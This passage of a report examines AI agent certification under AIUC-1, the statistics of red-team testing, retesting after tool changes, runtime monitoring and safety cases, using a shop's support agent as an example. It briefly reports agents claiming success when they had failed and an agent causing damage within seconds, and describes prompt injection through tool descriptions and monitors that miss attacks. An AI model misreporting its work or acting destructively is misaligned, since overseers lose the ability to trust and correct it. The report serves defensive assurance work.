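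Lovable had good reason to want outside approval. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes three earlier security incidents, which exposed source code, database credentials and user records. In the latest, Lovable closed a researcher's report without passing it on, and the flaw stayed open for 48 days. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another, so an audit should look for this kind of flaw, but it is unclear whether it would have found this one.

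The certificate is weaker evidence about the apps that people build with Lovable. The requirement on generated code covers safeguards that promote secure patterns but sets no maximum rate of insecure code. None of the six quarterly tests specifically covers the security of generated code, although a company could add it as one of its own risks. Even the best agent in Endor Labs' test usually failed to write code that both worked and was secure, so customers still need to test what the agent builds for them.

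### Zeltser's objections

The security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three objections to AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The first is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. A seller could certify a cautious version of its agent and advertise the certificate next to a more powerful one.

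AIUC has since answered part of this. Its July submission cites new guidance on scoping an audit and explains that the scope depends on the agent's abilities, its architecture and where the company uses it. It also proposes definitions that separate an agent from an "agentic system", which includes the tools, permissions, memory, other agents and human oversight around it. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone can't establish whether a deployment is under control. This is a better basis for an audit, but the seller still chooses which system to submit. Some certificates also cover several products at once. UiPath, an automation software company, obtained one for a suite of at least three.

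Zeltser's second objection is that sellers choose their own auditors, who want repeat business. He thinks promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC reports. AIUC-1 limits this problem because the seller can't choose who runs the technical tests. AIUC also observes new auditors at work, and Sensiba (2026) received full accreditation only after AIUC had observed its audit of Cresta, a customer-service company.

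But this makes everything depend on AIUC, which leads to the third objection. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. AIUC's staff also help companies close gaps before the audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

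Other participants have overlapping roles too. UiPath helped write the standard under which it holds a certificate. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, holds a certificate for its own agents and provides a platform for AIUC-1 audits. A buyer can't tell from a press release whether anyone passed an agent that should have failed, though these overlaps don't show that anyone did.

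### Does the insurance keep the tester honest?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* describes AIUC as underwriting the risk, with customers insured through Lloyd's of London. According to Mindgard, AIUC sets the price and arranges the cover in return for a commission, and the insurer appears to pay the claims. If so, a bad year would damage AIUC's reputation and reduce its future commissions, but the insurer would bear most of the immediate loss.

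Insurers can still improve assurance, because they learn from claims how often certified agents fail in real use. But they need enough claims to learn from, and one fault could produce many at once. ElevenLabs, the first company with a policy tied to AIUC-1, runs more than three million voice agents for other businesses, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). An insurer that priced each agent as a separate risk would badly underestimate the effect of a flaw shared by all of them.

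Buyers should also ask whether the policy covers tools that the company connects after certification. A payout can make up for a wrong refund but can't undo a leak of customer records.

A related proposal, in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require developers of the most advanced AI to buy liability insurance, so that the organisation assessing the risk has its own money at stake. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that current approaches can be "actively harmful" and would have a dedicated board set audit standards. A board would separate writing the standards from selling the tests. AIUC-1 may be moving slightly in this direction, since Sensiba reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which governs SOC 2, has announced a collaboration with AIUC.

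AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning would apply to AIUC-1 itself if most buyers relied on it alone.

### What a clean test can prove

AIUC reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, but doesn't report how many succeeded. Suppose that none did. If an agent fails a share p of all attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

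(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result. This rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 5,000 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

This still allows 600 successes in a million similar attempts. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a single success.

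One failure in 5,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.06% to about 0.095%. If the company fixes the failure and the agent then passes the same test, that shows the fix works against that attack, but the company can't count the whole set as 5,000 clean tests. It would need new attacks, because it used the old ones to improve the agent.

Tests are often less independent than their number suggests. Suppose the 5,000 attacks consist of 50 ideas with 100 variations each. If the agent resists one version of an idea, it will probably resist many of the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by

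1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variations per idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m at 100 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 5,000 tests are worth about 459 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 0.65%. If all the variations of an idea always gave the same result, the tests would be worth only 50, and the limit would be about 6%.

Spreading the tests over several products weakens them in the same way. UiPath reports more than 2,000 test scenarios and names three products. If it divided 2,000 scenarios equally among them, each product would have about 667, and passing them all would show a failure rate of at most 0.45% for that product.

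The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker will try to make them different. Claude Opus 5, for example, resisted nearly all attempts by Gray Swan's automated attacker but few of those by a better-trained version. Further tests against the weaker attacker would not have revealed this vulnerability, however many the model passed.

A buyer therefore needs to know much more than the number of tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors publish a standard description of an evaluation's context, because even rigorous tests can mislead when reported selectively. For an agent, the description should at least include the configuration, the kinds of attack, the number of failures and what the company changed afterwards.

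### Twenty servers make 190 pairs

Every result applies only to the configuration the tester used. If an agent stays the same for a year and passes four quarterly rounds of 5,000 new tests each, the tester can combine the rounds and lower the limit to 0.015%. If the company changes the agent between rounds, the tester can't combine them this way, because each round tested a different agent.

Connected tools make this harder because one server's text can change how an agent uses another's tools. The number of pairs among k servers is

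k(k − 1) / 2

so 20 servers make 190 pairs. Running 5,000 tests on every pair would take 950,000 tests. Adding one more server creates 20 new pairs and 100,000 more tests, even though the company may describe the change as "one new connector". An attack that needs three servers could go through any of 1,140 combinations.

Most pairs carry little risk, so a company should start with those that combine private data with a way to send it out. It can also reduce the number of pairs by dividing the 20 servers into four groups of five. If no agent loads tools from more than one group, only 40 pairs remain. Agents that use different groups must also not share memory or exchange messages, or text from one group could still reach another.

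### One support agent, changed twice

Suppose the shop gets a certificate for its support agent, which answers questions, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to £50. Two months later, the shop connects the agent to a courier's MCP server so it can track parcels and change delivery addresses. Later, the shop lets the agent settle claims for lost parcels with the courier's AI agent.

| Earlier evidence | After adding the courier's server | After adding the courier's agent |
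|---|---|---|
| Review of the refund code and daily limit | Survives if the code is the same and the server can't move money | Survives for refunds, but doesn't cover settlements |
| Review of the customer login check | Survives for orders, but repeat it for address changes | Add a separate identity check for the courier's agent |
| Tests of attacks typed by customers | Repeat, because the model now reads the server's text too | Repeat, including attempts to reach the courier's agent through the shop's |
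| Tests for data leaks | Repeat, because addresses now leave the shop | Repeat over whole conversations |
| Tests of answers about shop policy | Repeat a sample | Repeat a sample |
| Checks on suppliers | Check who runs the server and how it is updated | Check who runs the agent and whether they announce changes |
| Logs and emergency plan | Confirm that logs include the new calls and that staff can disconnect the server | Agree how to match both companies' records and who can stop a settlement |

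A new tool description becomes part of every conversation, so most of the earlier evidence about the model's behaviour no longer applies. Evidence about ordinary code mostly still holds, because the refund limit works the same way whatever the model reads. The shop also has to look for harms that the old tests didn't cover. For example, an attacker who changes a delivery address can steal a parcel worth far more than £50 without asking for a refund.

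AIUC's list of material changes gives a good starting point for deciding when to repeat tests. For this shop, the triggers would be:

- a new tool, server or partner, or a new permission for an existing one
- a changed tool description or agent card
- a new model, even if the supplier replaces it without being asked
- a change to the agent's instructions, memory or approval limits
- a much larger number of customers, or a new kind of customer
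- an incident, a near miss or a newly published attack that might work

The shop can detect some of these changes automatically, for example by comparing tool descriptions with the pinned versions. It cannot directly detect when the courier has given its agent a new model. A contract can require the courier to announce such changes, but the courier may not know about a change that its own supplier made. The shop could also send the courier's agent the same invented claims every day and look for changes in its answers. This would catch obvious changes but could easily miss a rare or deliberate fault.

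### Revising the standard more often

Frequent revision keeps a standard from omitting whole technologies. An older version of AIUC-1 would have given buyers of coding agents less protection against leaked credentials. But companies have to follow every revision and update their records. Certificates also become harder to compare, since two agents with AIUC-1 certificates can have been certified under different versions. Another revision is due on 15 October, so a certificate from July would reflect the latest version for only three months.

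Revising a certification standard doesn't produce evidence about a particular agent. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results. Even those can be out of date, because if changes happen at random times, an average of about six weeks passes between a change and the next quarterly test. The postmark-mcp server apparently went from its first upload to a malicious version in two days.

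### Retesting after each change

Retesting when something changes closes most of this gap, but it can become a lot of work. If an agent uses 20 servers and each changes about once a month, the shop faces a change nearly every working day. Repeating every test after each change would delay useful updates, including security fixes.

AIUC recommends repeating only the affected tests if the company can demonstrate that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is easy to demonstrate for a refund limit in ordinary code, but difficult for a model that reads all its tool descriptions together, because a change to one description can affect any of the model's decisions. Separating tools into groups saves money as well as reducing risk, since a change in one group needn't trigger tests of the others.

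The company also has an incentive to describe changes as minor. An outside auditor could reduce this incentive by agreeing with the company in advance on which changes require a test, then checking the configuration history for any that were not tested.

### Limits that hold whatever tools are added

Evidence is easiest to keep up to date when it is about limits that don't depend on the model. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company can show an auditor the list of permitted tools, the transaction limits and the record of each call, and an outside tester can try to get past the limits. If they hold, the test result should still be valid after the company changes the model.

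But a limit on one tool doesn't restrict another. If the shop connects a server that issues gift vouchers, an attacker who has reached the daily refund limit can ask for vouchers instead. The shop should put the limit in the system that controls its money and count refunds, vouchers and settlements together. It has to update the limit whenever it adds a tool that can give away value in a new form.

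Strict limits also turn away honest customers, and they don't work for every type of harm. For example, no sensible numerical limit would block false answers about bereavement fares while allowing true ones.

### Monitoring the agent at work

Runtime monitoring checks what an agent does in real use, so it can catch problems that appear only with a particular tool or partner. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "runtime assurance" and "validated deployment" as separate principles. The distinction is sensible because testing before release can't cover a partner that changes afterwards.

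The main costs are storing detailed and often private records, and paying people to investigate alarms. Anthropic's early tests of auto mode had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would trigger 40 false alarms a day. Staff who investigate that many may start to dismiss alarms as quickly as developers approve permission prompts.

Monitoring also has to be fast enough to prevent damage. The PocketOS agent caused damage in nine seconds, so an alert to a person would have arrived too late. A monitor that can block actions avoids this delay, but it can also stop legitimate work. AIUC advises companies to test whether staff can pause an agent or withdraw its access, which is more useful than a written emergency plan.

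Even a specialised monitor can miss a lot, as the one that Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested on MCP servers did.

### Testing the whole sequence of actions

Trajectory-based testing grades the full sequence of steps an agent takes during a task, as well as the result. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent opens three other customers' orders before finding the right one. A test that checks only the final database would pass the agent because the refund is correct, but a trajectory-based test would catch the privacy breach.

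This kind of testing is particularly helpful after a change, because the shop can rerun old tasks and compare the agent's steps with those it took before. If the agent now sends a customer's address to the courier while answering a question about opening hours, something has gone wrong even if the answer is right.

The tester needs reliable evidence for this. AIUC recommends using records of the tool calls, their inputs and results, the permissions used and any human approvals, and treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. This seems right, because agents in several experiments reported success when they had failed.

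Testers also have to decide which sequences of actions are acceptable, and good agents often solve the same problem in different ways. A test that accepts only one sequence will fail harmless variations. If a second model grades the agent, the grader's mistakes will affect the results.

The number of possible call sequences also grows quickly as tools are added. An agent with five tools and six steps has 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences. With eight tools it has 262,144, before counting the different inputs to each call. A tester can sample only a few of these, and can't include a partner agent's private steps unless the partner shares its records.

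### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For example, the shop might claim that its agent can't cost it more than £1,000 a day, for these reasons:

1. The payment system rejects refunds once the daily total reaches £1,000.
2. The agent has no other way to give away money.
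3. Nobody can raise the limit through the agent.

When the shop connects the courier's agent, the second claim becomes false, because the support agent can now accept too little for a lost parcel. The evidence for the first claim is still good. The shop can see at once which claim has failed, and can either add settlements to the daily limit or make a person approve them. A certificate or a list of test scores doesn't show this.

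Safety cases take skilled people a long time to write and review, and they can make a weak argument look thorough. For example, if nobody thinks of parcel theft, the case will contain no claim about delivery addresses, though every claim in it may be true. A reviewer from outside the company is more likely to notice a missing claim, but only if they understand the agent well enough.

A recent assessment of a product for controlling agents took a similar approach. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that NCC Group checked 72 security claims about the gateway, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The published report lists no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility. A buyer can compare those claims with its own needs more easily than it could interpret a single pass mark.

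The assessment covers only version 26.2 of the gateway, which FIOR released on 12 November 2026. FIOR says the process took just under six months, and the shop couldn't wait that long each time the courier updated its server. The shop would have to revise its own safety case within days, which is realistic only if most of the claims depend on code that the courier can't change.
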